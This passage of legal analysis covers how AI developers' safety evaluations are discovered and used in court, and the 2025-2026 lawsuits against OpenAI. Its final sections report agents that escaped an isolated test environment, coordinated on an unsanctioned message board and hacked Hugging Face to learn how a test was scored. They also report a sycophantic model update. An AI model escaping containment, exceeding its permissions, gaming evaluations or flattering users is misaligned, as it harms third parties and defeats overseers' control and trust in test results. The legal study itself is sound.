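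Customers sued and asked for the report. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, and the district judge upheld the order. Although litigation was likely when Mandiant wrote the report, the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without that prospect. The bank needed to know how the hacker got in whether or not anyone sued. The earlier contract, the similar list of services and the report's wide circulation also counted against the bank.

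A developer that routed its hacking tests through its lawyers would have a weaker case than Capital One. Nobody has yet been injured when it runs the tests, so it cannot point to a particular lawsuit it expects. Its own safety framework may require the tests, and it gives the results to the people who decide on the release. This suggests it would have run the tests even if it expected no lawsuit.

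A company can withhold some investigation records from plaintiffs by running a separate investigation for its lawyers. After a 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for ordinary business purposes and another help its lawyers prepare for litigation. A federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's work. An AI developer could do the same after an incident, although a plaintiff would still get the first team's findings.

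A developer generally cannot tell the jury that a careful evaluation cleared its model and then claim privilege over that evaluation. If it wants to use its tests as evidence of care, it has to let the plaintiff examine them, including the runs that went badly.

### Rulings on tests of AI models

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal court in California protected some tests of an AI model from disclosure. Lawyers for a group of authors had prompted ChatGPT to see what it would reproduce or summarise from their clients' books, and they put some of the results in their complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including the attempts that had produced nothing useful. The district judge held that the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking about how to question the model and that OpenAI could have only those that produced the results in the complaint.

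This ruling is a poor precedent for a developer's red-teaming, because the authors' lawyers designed their tests for a lawsuit. It would be more useful to the dairy, whose lawyers could try hundreds of prompts on the model and withhold most of the failures. An expert who relied on the tests in court, however, would have to disclose much more.

In 2026, courts applied the rules on privilege and work product to people who used AI to prepare their cases. In *Memorandum*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) explained why neither protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with a generative AI platform. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, material that a client creates without direction from a lawyer is not work product, whether written by hand or with AI. But a Michigan federal court held that a plaintiff who had no lawyer did not waive work product protection by using AI tools. Neither ruling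 concerned a developer's safety tests, but if courts apply Rakoff's approach to them, engineers who red-team a model on their own initiative will struggle to claim work product.

### Self-criticism

Some companies have argued for a broader privilege that would protect candid reviews of their own failings. The idea goes back to a 1970 case in which a court protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. The companies argue that people will stop writing honest reviews if their opponents can read them.

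Most courts have rejected or narrowly limited this privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court ordered the company to produce them, holding that no such privilege covers routine safety reviews from before an accident. It reasoned that companies have many reasons to look for dangers even without the privilege, including avoiding lawsuits, and do not normally expect these reviews to stay confidential.

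The minutes in *Dowling* resemble the engineer's report, since both are routine records of a search for danger. The court was more open to a privilege for reviews written after an accident. Unless a statute creates a privilege for AI testing, a developer should assume that an injured person's lawyers will read its evaluations.

### Why the company's own report usually comes in

Even after obtaining the report, the dairy can show it to the jury only if the report is relevant. The judge can still exclude it if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. For this reason, a judge would probably exclude an alarming bioweapons result from a trial about a worm.

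The developer would next object that the engineer's report is hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. But under the federal rules, an employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job is not hearsay when an opponent uses it against the company. The engineer's report falls under this rule, and so would a colleague's chat message saying that the filter was not ready.

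The rule does not help a company that wants to use its own report. The developer could call the engineer to testify or show that the report is a business record, which requires that staff made it at about the time of the tests as part of their regular work. A report written with a lawsuit in mind has trouble meeting this standard. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to let a railway use the statement that a train's engineer had given the company after a collision, because such statements were for litigation rather than for running a railway. Routine evaluations from before the release are therefore much more useful to the defence than a reassuring study ordered after the attack.

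If the dairy reads out only the page with the worm result, the developer can insist that the jury also see any other part that fairness requires. That might include a page explaining that the test had no safeguards.

Reports by outside evaluators are more complicated because they are not the developer's own statements. OpenAI may, however, have adopted the SecureBio findings that it repeats approvingly in a system card. The dairy can avoid the problem if it needs to prove only that the developer had a warning. If someone wrote to the developer, "your model can write worms," the dairy can use the letter to show that the developer was on notice, without offering it as proof that the claim was true.

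The same distinction applies to the internal report. A score from a crude test may be good evidence of what the company believed about the model, even if it doesn't reliably measure what the model could do. The judge can admit the score only as evidence of the company's belief and tell the jury so.

### Expert evidence about a benchmark

To prove that the released model could have written this worm, the dairy will need an expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the dairy must show that it is more likely than not that the expert is qualified, uses reliable methods and will help the jury. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also considered whether the method is testable and peer-reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control it, and how widely specialists accept it. California's state courts apply their own version of these rules and exclude speculative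 opinions.

A hacking benchmark with fixed tasks and scoring does well on some of these factors. Its error rate is harder to establish, because nobody knows the true abilities of the models it has tested. A judge will also ask whether the tasks are relevant enough to the worm, since solving textbook puzzles about software flaws does not show that a model can write a program that spreads between industrial computers.

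*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a judge might compare a test with an accident. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died and he was badly hurt.

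Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested the collision warning and emergency braking systems of three other 2019 cars to show that none of them would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the tests were too unlike the crash. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida required the tests to be substantially similar to the crash and considered each phase of the testing separately in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

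| Phase | Conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight, 25 mph, approaching a target car from behind in the same lane | Excluded |
| 2 | Night, about 60 mph, approaching the side of a target vehicle | Admitted |
| 3 | Night, about the same speed as McGee, with a black Tahoe, signs and a flashing red light | Admitted |

Tesla argued that the first two phases only illustrated the state of the technology and did not need to resemble the crash. Bloom disagreed because Tesla wanted jurors to conclude from all three phases that no car could have avoided the collision.

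Harrington had also left the other cars' driver-assistance features off. Tesla said this was accurate because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs disputed this. Because the jury had to settle the dispute, Bloom admitted the tests and said she would probably tell jurors that the features had been off.

An AI case could raise the same problem. The engineer tested the model without safeguards, and the two sides may disagree about whether the criminal got past them. A judge following Bloom would let the jury hear the result along with an explanation of the difference. A test of short coding exercises, offered by the developer to prove its model harmless, would be more like the first phase.

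Bloom left most other weaknesses for cross-examination. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Bloom admitted her testimony anyway. Bloom excluded two opinions by another expert, Alan Moore, about insufficient driver training and Tesla's use of unfinished "beta" software, but allowed the rest of his evidence.

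Many AI evaluations now use another model to grade the answers, which raises the question of who can vouch for the grades. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, under which machine-generated evidence presented without an expert would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The dairy's simplest course would be to have its expert check a sample of the grades by hand.

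### Changes made after the incident

If the developer adds the stronger filter a week after the worm hits the dairy, jurors might see this as an admission that the model had been unsafe. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the dairy from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the earlier injury less likely.

The rule is meant to encourage people to fix dangers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2024) applied it to Denmark's tax authority, a plaintiff that had tightened its guidelines on refund claims after discovering possible weaknesses. Admitting the new guidelines as evidence would have punished the authority for improving them. By the same reasoning, the developer could not use the dairy's later purchase of better security software to prove the dairy had been careless.

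Rule 407 has exceptions. If the developer tells the jury that no better filter was feasible, the dairy can show that the developer installed one a week later. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If the worm hit another business in March and the developer added the filter later that month, but the dairy's computers failed in April because the filter had not yet reached every customer, the dairy can use the March update as evidence.

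Tests run after an incident often fall outside the rule as well. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court admitted a stress test that the manufacturer had run on a part after a crash, because it saw the test as a way to find the problem rather than fix it. On this view, the honeypot tests that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in could be evidence of how readily GPT-5.6 Sol attacked forbidden targets. The rule would more naturally cover any retraining that OpenAI did in response.

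California's rule is narrower, excluding later safety measures only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man was badly injured when his vehicle went off a mountain road, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. After the accident, the manufacturer replaced the aluminium with stronger iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change because strict product liability doesn't require negligence or culpable conduct. It also doubted that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the improvement out of one case.

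That argument is stronger for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where one update can protect millions of users. But developers update models constantly and for many reasons, so a later version that refuses more requests may be weak evidence about the earlier one.

The rules on showing a jury later design changes can differ between state and federal court. Federal courts generally follow Rule 407 even when state law governs the claim. In *Maiorano v. Home Depot USA, Inc. et al*, for example, defendants in a federal court in California relied on it when they asked the judge to exclude evidence of design changes to a sawhorse. The chatbot user with the damaged liver can show the jury the filter that the developer added after her injury if she brings her product claim in a California state court, but probably not in a federal court there.

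### What jurors did with Ford's crash tests

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* is the best-known example of a company's own tests turning a jury against it. In 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw.

Ford had crash-tested prototypes before it sold the car. Backing into a barrier at 21 miles per hour could drive the fuel tank forward and puncture it. There was evidence that changes costing about $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive who had run crash testing said senior managers knew the results when they approved the design.

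In 1978, the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld that amount in 1981. The court thought the jury could find that Ford had weighed human lives against profits and consciously disregarded the danger.

Gary Schwartz argued in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that much of what people believe about the case is wrong. The "Pinto memo" compared the $137 million cost of a safety improvement with $49.5 million in benefits, valuing each life at $200,000. Ford had written it for the federal safety regulator, which supplied the value of a life, and it covered fuel leaks in rollovers of all American cars and light trucks. It did not address the Pinto's rear-end collisions or Ford's legal bills. The jury never saw the memo. Schwartz also argued that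 the Pinto's overall safety record was similar to that of other small cars, though its record on fires after rear-end collisions was worse.

These corrections matter, but they do not discredit the verdict. The jury did see the crash tests and an internal report recommending that Ford save $20.9 million by delaying a device to protect fuel tanks. The memo's fame probably makes it harder for companies to believe that a written safety trade-off can ever help them.

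Schwartz identified a real conflict in the law. The Hand formula requires a company to compare costs and harm, but jurors may punish the company for writing that comparison down. In mock-jury experiments published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that making this comparison did not protect companies from punitive damages and could increase them. A developer should still record why it chose one safeguard over another. It would do better to justify the choice by explaining which users would lose what, and which other protections they would have, than by citing its own savings.

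Ford's tests had much less effect in an Indiana courtroom. The state prosecuted the company for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a 1973 Pinto. The judge excluded most of the internal documents about other model years, and Ford showed films of crash tests at about 50 miles per hour in which comparable cars also leaked fuel. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. Because the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, the same films might not have won Ford a civil trial. The case shows how much can depend on whether a judge considers tests of one version relevant to another. The dairy would face this problem if the only damning report concerned an earlier version of the model.

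### Tesla's records in *Benavides*

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used several kinds of records. The car's data showed that it had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian without sounding an alarm or braking. Tesla had also recorded Autopilot locking McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He could regain access by pulling over and shifting into Park and then Drive. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

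AI developers keep records similar to those of the lockouts, such as a log showing that a filter repeatedly blocked a customer's requests while the account stayed open. If the customer later causes harm, that log would be stronger evidence against the developer than a general benchmark, because it concerns the person who did the harm.

Missing records can also hurt a company. Particle News' *Miami Jury Hears Tesla Autopilot Spotted Parked SUV but Did Not Brake* reports that a Tesla engineer conceded at trial that the company kept no records of Autopilot crashes until March 2018, three years after launching the system. Jurors can ask how a company without such records was learning from accidents, even if it had no duty to create them for a future lawsuit. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), Tesla also tried to exclude evidence of other Autopilot crashes as too different from the one at issue,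 but the judge refused.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

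The jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver, McGee, so Rane slightly overstates the verdict in citing it as a sign that jurors are unconvinced when AI companies blame the human user. The jurors seem to have accepted that McGee was mainly to blame but still thought Tesla should have done something about drivers like him.

The jurors could have accepted Harrington's tests and still found against Tesla. Those tests concerned whether any 2019 car would have warned the driver or braked in time. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, as Cadillac already did with a similar system. A test can rebut only a claim about the defect it measures. Similarly, excellent jailbreak scores would not rebut a claim that an AI developer should have closed a criminal's account.

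### From knowledge to punitive damages

Punitive damages, unlike compensation for the victim's losses, depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for others' safety. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved, for example by authorising the conduct.

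A developer's release procedure can supply this evidence. If the company's leaders received the engineer's report and approved the release without the filter, the dairy can show who knew what and when. If the engineer never shared the report, it may prove negligence but probably not that a senior person consciously disregarded the danger. The documents that make a safety process accountable can therefore also help a plaintiff win punitive damages. Such damages are much less likely if the leaders receive the report and add the filter.

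Florida's test is at least as strict. Its statute requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases against car manufacturers, the Florida Supreme Court has asked whether the company showed a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter.

Tesla argued before the trial that it could not meet that description. It relied on *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, a case about a driver whose Model 3 went under a lorry's trailer while Autopilot was on. Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote for a Florida appeals court that the driver's estate could not seek punitive damages. The evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers to stay alert.

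In *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury consider punitive damages because there was more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have done. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, had recommended that carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. Other manufacturers had shown that such restrictions were possible, and an expert said that Tesla had the technology to impose them. The court also cited public statements that arguably misrepresented the system's limits. It concluded that a jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profits.

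The warnings and available technology from before the crash were enough for Bloom to reach this conclusion without relying on Tesla's December 2023 recall, which Tesla said was inadmissible. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order Denying Motion to Strike* explains that the court had earlier described the recall report as probably a subsequent remedial measure but had not ruled on whether the jury could hear about it.

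A plaintiff suing an AI developer could make the same argument with a test showing the danger, a competitor's safeguard, an internal trial showing that the developer could have added one, and a decision to release without it. The test result alone would not be enough, because many companies, such as makers of kitchen knives, know that their products will injure some people and are not reckless merely for selling them.

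In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July jointly with other business groups in support of Tesla, argued that such verdicts would discourage companies from adding safety technology at all and that jurors had judged a 2019 car with hindsight.

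Part of the appeal concerns Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Bloom tripled the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million, so the $200 million award was within it. The Chamber would triple only Tesla's share of $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million and would cut the award by about $72 million. It cites a 2023 tobacco case in which the Florida Supreme Court used the compensatory damages left after subtracting the victim's share of the fault. The federal constitution also forbids grossly excessive awards, and the Chamber thinks a 1:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages might be the maximum here.

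The choice of starting point would greatly affect the cap in misuse cases if a court divided fault between the criminal and the developer. If a jury put the dairy's losses at $10 million and the developer's share of the fault at 20%, the cap would be $6 million under the Chamber's approach and $30 million under Bloom's.

### When test records help the defendant

Good test results have most clearly helped companies defend against punitive damages. In *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986), a woman died when her car's fuel tank exploded after a rear-end collision, and a jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the award. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce emphasises that the car had met the applicable performance standards in its compliance test. A company whose product has passed a serious test has at least some reason to believe it is safe, which is hard to reconcile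 with conduct close to manslaughter.

Passing a test is a weaker defence to a claim for compensation, because a product can meet a standard and still have a defect that the standard does not cover. A pass also helps the company less if the company had other evidence that the test missed the defect.

Other victories are harder to credit to testing. *Banner* was decided on industry standards and warnings, and Kuntz's opinion does not describe a particular test that cleared the system. In 2023, a California jury sided with Tesla in the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). The jury was not convinced that Autopilot had caused the crash, but this does not show that Tesla's test records persuaded it.

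The developer in the dairy's case could not rely on a compliance test as Chrysler did, because American law sets no comparable standard for how well a model must resist requests for malware. It would have to show that it had set a sensible threshold in advance, tried hard to make the model fail, and changed its plans when the results were bad. The engineer's report would help show this if it were followed by an order to install the filter.

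## Evaluations in the lawsuits against AI companies

Plaintiffs are now asking courts to apply these rules to AI developers, usually OpenAI. Most of the public information about OpenAI's testing comes from unproven allegations in their complaints. OpenAI has admitted some of these allegations and disputes much of the rest, and outside investigators have closely examined one incident.

### One week of testing for GPT-4o

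Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o, the model their son used, before a Google event in May 2024. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before its release and that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

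Both accounts of the testing could be true. A large team can run many tests in a week, and a model can pass all of them if none resembles a months-long conversation with a suicidal teenager. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The original test plan therefore matters more to the parents' case than how long the testing took, because the plan would show what OpenAI left out.

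The one-week claim also appears in other suits, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and Florida's suit. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that OpenAI's preparedness team later called the process "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". These suits do not independently confirm one another, since much of the story seems to come from a single July 2024 Washington Post article, in which OpenAI denied cutting corners.

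The preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks such as hacking and biological weapons, so its reported remarks are evidence that those tests were hurried. They do not show that OpenAI dropped any test involving suicidal users. The Raines could face the same problem as the chatbot user with the damaged liver, who could not win if the cancelled weeks of testing had nothing to do with medicines.

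This evidence can also be weaker if it dates from after the model's release. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, published his warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" on 17 May 2024, four days after GPT-4o launched. The *Lines* complaint attributes the warning to OpenAI's top safety researchers and says that the company rushed GPT-4o to market after hearing it and after Altman had promised to do better. The warning may still be evidence of how the company worked that spring, but OpenAI cannot have ignored it when it decided to release the model.

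The same complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update that it released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. It later said that the update did well in its tests and that users liked it, but that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It released the update despite the testers' doubts and afterwards called this the wrong decision.

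The explanation gives anyone harmed by that update a nearly full account of what OpenAI knew and failed to check. It is less useful to the Raines, because Adam died two weeks before the update came out. They could still argue that a company with no sycophancy test in April 2025 probably had none in May 2024.

Some plaintiffs allege both that OpenAI did not look for the danger and that it knew about it. Allan Brooks blames ChatGPT for a mental health crisis that harmed his finances and reputation. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed on his behalf, calls the harm the "foreseeable consequence" of a decision to curtail safety testing. It also alleges that OpenAI knew its design would cause some users depression and psychosis. American plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, but each theory needs different evidence. Brooks has to show what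 the missing tests would have found if OpenAI did not know about the danger. If it did know, he needs documents that show this, and the missing tests matter much less.

### Thirty-three cases before one judge

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits make up Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. This type of proceeding puts similar cases from different California counties before a single judge, who can decide shared questions once. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

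In November 2025, lawyers for several plaintiffs asked the court to coordinate eight cases. They wrote that all eight alleged a lack of reasonable safety testing in OpenAI's design and distribution of ChatGPT, and that they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each. OpenAI supported the request. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which covered 12 cases.

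Coordinating the lawsuits could make the test records easier to get, because the plaintiffs mostly want the same documents about the same model, and one order to produce them would serve everyone. But a ruling that those documents are privileged or irrelevant could hurt every family's case.

At first, though, coordination paused the cases, because Murphy's order stayed all of them until the court system assigned a trial judge. During the stay, nobody could file discovery motions or continue arguing over whether the complaints stated valid claims, but the lawyers still had to discuss existing discovery disputes in good faith.

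Some legal questions could end a claim before anyone considers the tests. The National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing other people's content. They may also argue that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, although the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to accept this at an early stage. Even OpenAI's argument that it provides a service has some support in California, where a trial court dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta in 2023, partly because it considered Facebook more like a service than a product. A federal court in the state instead examined social media platforms feature by feature that year.

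Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both estates blame ChatGPT. Her estate's case is in the coordinated state proceeding, but his estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceeding would resolve all of its issues, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Two courts may therefore hear evidence about the same conversations and safety tests, and they could reach different conclusions.

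### What OpenAI learned from its users

A developer learns from pre-release tests that some conversations will probably go wrong. It can learn which ones, and who is having them, by monitoring use after release. That later knowledge is at issue in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a suit by a woman who alleges that her former boyfriend stalked her and that OpenAI fed his delusions through ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also alleges that the company knew he was dangerous.

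The two sides disagree about when OpenAI found out. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, when it was "first informed of the situation", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman sued the next day, and her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. Asking a court for one person's logs is much easier than asking for every relevant evaluation of a model.

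Those logs would show what the man typed, but not necessarily what anyone at OpenAI knew. If software flags a conversation and no employee reads the flag, OpenAI can argue that it had no actual knowledge of the danger. The woman could reply that a company with a system for finding dangerous users should have someone check what it finds. The Raines make a related allegation that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued.

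A developer's knowledge of a particular user can also make the rest of a negligence case easier to prove. The developer can foresee harm from this person, the precaution may be as simple as suspending one account, and it is easier to see how the precaution could have helped. Causation can still be disputed, because a suspended user can open another account or switch to a competitor's chatbot.

A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Evidence that GPT-4o sometimes mishandled violent conversations in tests would address only part of this defence, and the gunman's own conversations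 would be more relevant.

The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting there, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If OpenAI did see that activity, the dispute would be about what the company should have done in response, and even careful testing before release would not settle that question.

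### Promises of safety in the state suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices, and the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The alleged one-week evaluation could support several of these counts. It is evidence of carelessness for the negligence claim and, for the misrepresentation claim, that OpenAI had less reason to call its product safe than customers believed.

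The claim that Altman overruled his staff also supports the Florida Attorney General's attempt to hold him personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct, which evidence that the company as a whole tested too little would not establish.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs gave OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, that some of its safeguards were easy to get around, and that it went from one release to the next without enough testing.

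To win a claim for injury, the dairy would have to connect its ruined computers to something the developer did carelessly. In a consumer protection case about deception, a state can often win without proving that any particular person was hurt, if it shows that the company's statements were likely to mislead. An internal test that contradicts an advertisement is ideal evidence of this. A developer that publishes a bad result in its system card can better answer the charge that it hid the danger, but later plaintiffs can use the card to prove that it knew about the danger.

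All eight states also complain about AI agents acting against their users' intentions, and they cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

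### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The test involved hacking, but KQED points out that nobody had told the models to leave the environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing.

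The State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, told the company that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant records. Alabama, one of the states behind the letter, opened its own investigation later that month, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

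METR also investigated, and its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

That finding about motive may help a plaintiff. Developers already knew that models sometimes cheat on tests, so an agent breaking rules to find out how a test is scored was fairly familiar behavior, though how far these agents went was a surprise. As in the burning rat case, a court could decide that OpenAI should have foreseen the general kind of trouble, even if not how it would happen.

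### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegations that the company tested models that it "knew to be dangerous" and that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable". *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

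The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it says came from company officials. It accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its protections could not contain the models.

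The table compares the state's main allegations about the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's statements and others' accounts. The state's estimate of the attack's length comes from Katz (2026), *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

| | California alleges | OpenAI has said | Others have found or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack | Hundreds of agents attacked for about two and a half days | An agent escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part (METR) |
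| The test environment | It was flawed and exploitable | Protections during evaluations need strengthening | Supposedly isolated agents were communicating (METR) |
| Monitoring | OpenAI ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks | Monitoring of internal tests needs strengthening | Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it (KQED) |

OpenAI has therefore admitted that the attack happened and that its protections could be better. It has not admitted the two allegations the state most needs to prove: that those protections were unreasonable at the time, and that OpenAI ignored earlier warnings.

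The 80 incidents are hard to interpret without more detail. They could include dozens of earlier escapes, or consist mostly of minor events in which an agent briefly exceeded its permissions. Their dates also matter, because an incident in September could not have warned OpenAI about an attack in July. The state accuses the company of withholding "detailed information about the full universe of incidents" and answering subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If a judge orders fuller disclosure, the first thing to check is how many agents had left a test environment before July.

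"Knew to be dangerous" also combines knowledge of what the models could do with knowledge of how they might behave. OpenAI certainly knew that its models could hack, since it was testing that ability. But the honeypot tests, which measure whether models tend to attack someone without permission, came only after the break-in. To show that OpenAI knew of this tendency beforehand, the state will need earlier incidents, staff warnings or results from other tests.

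The state brings two claims, neither for negligence. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing was unfair and that its assurances about safety were deceptive. According to the state, OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years while telling the public that it had strong safeguards. Those warnings help show that OpenAI could foresee an attack.

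Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court also counted misleading statements to the public as violations. In a 2022 case over pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. The rate was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so high because the company had sent out so many deceptive communications.

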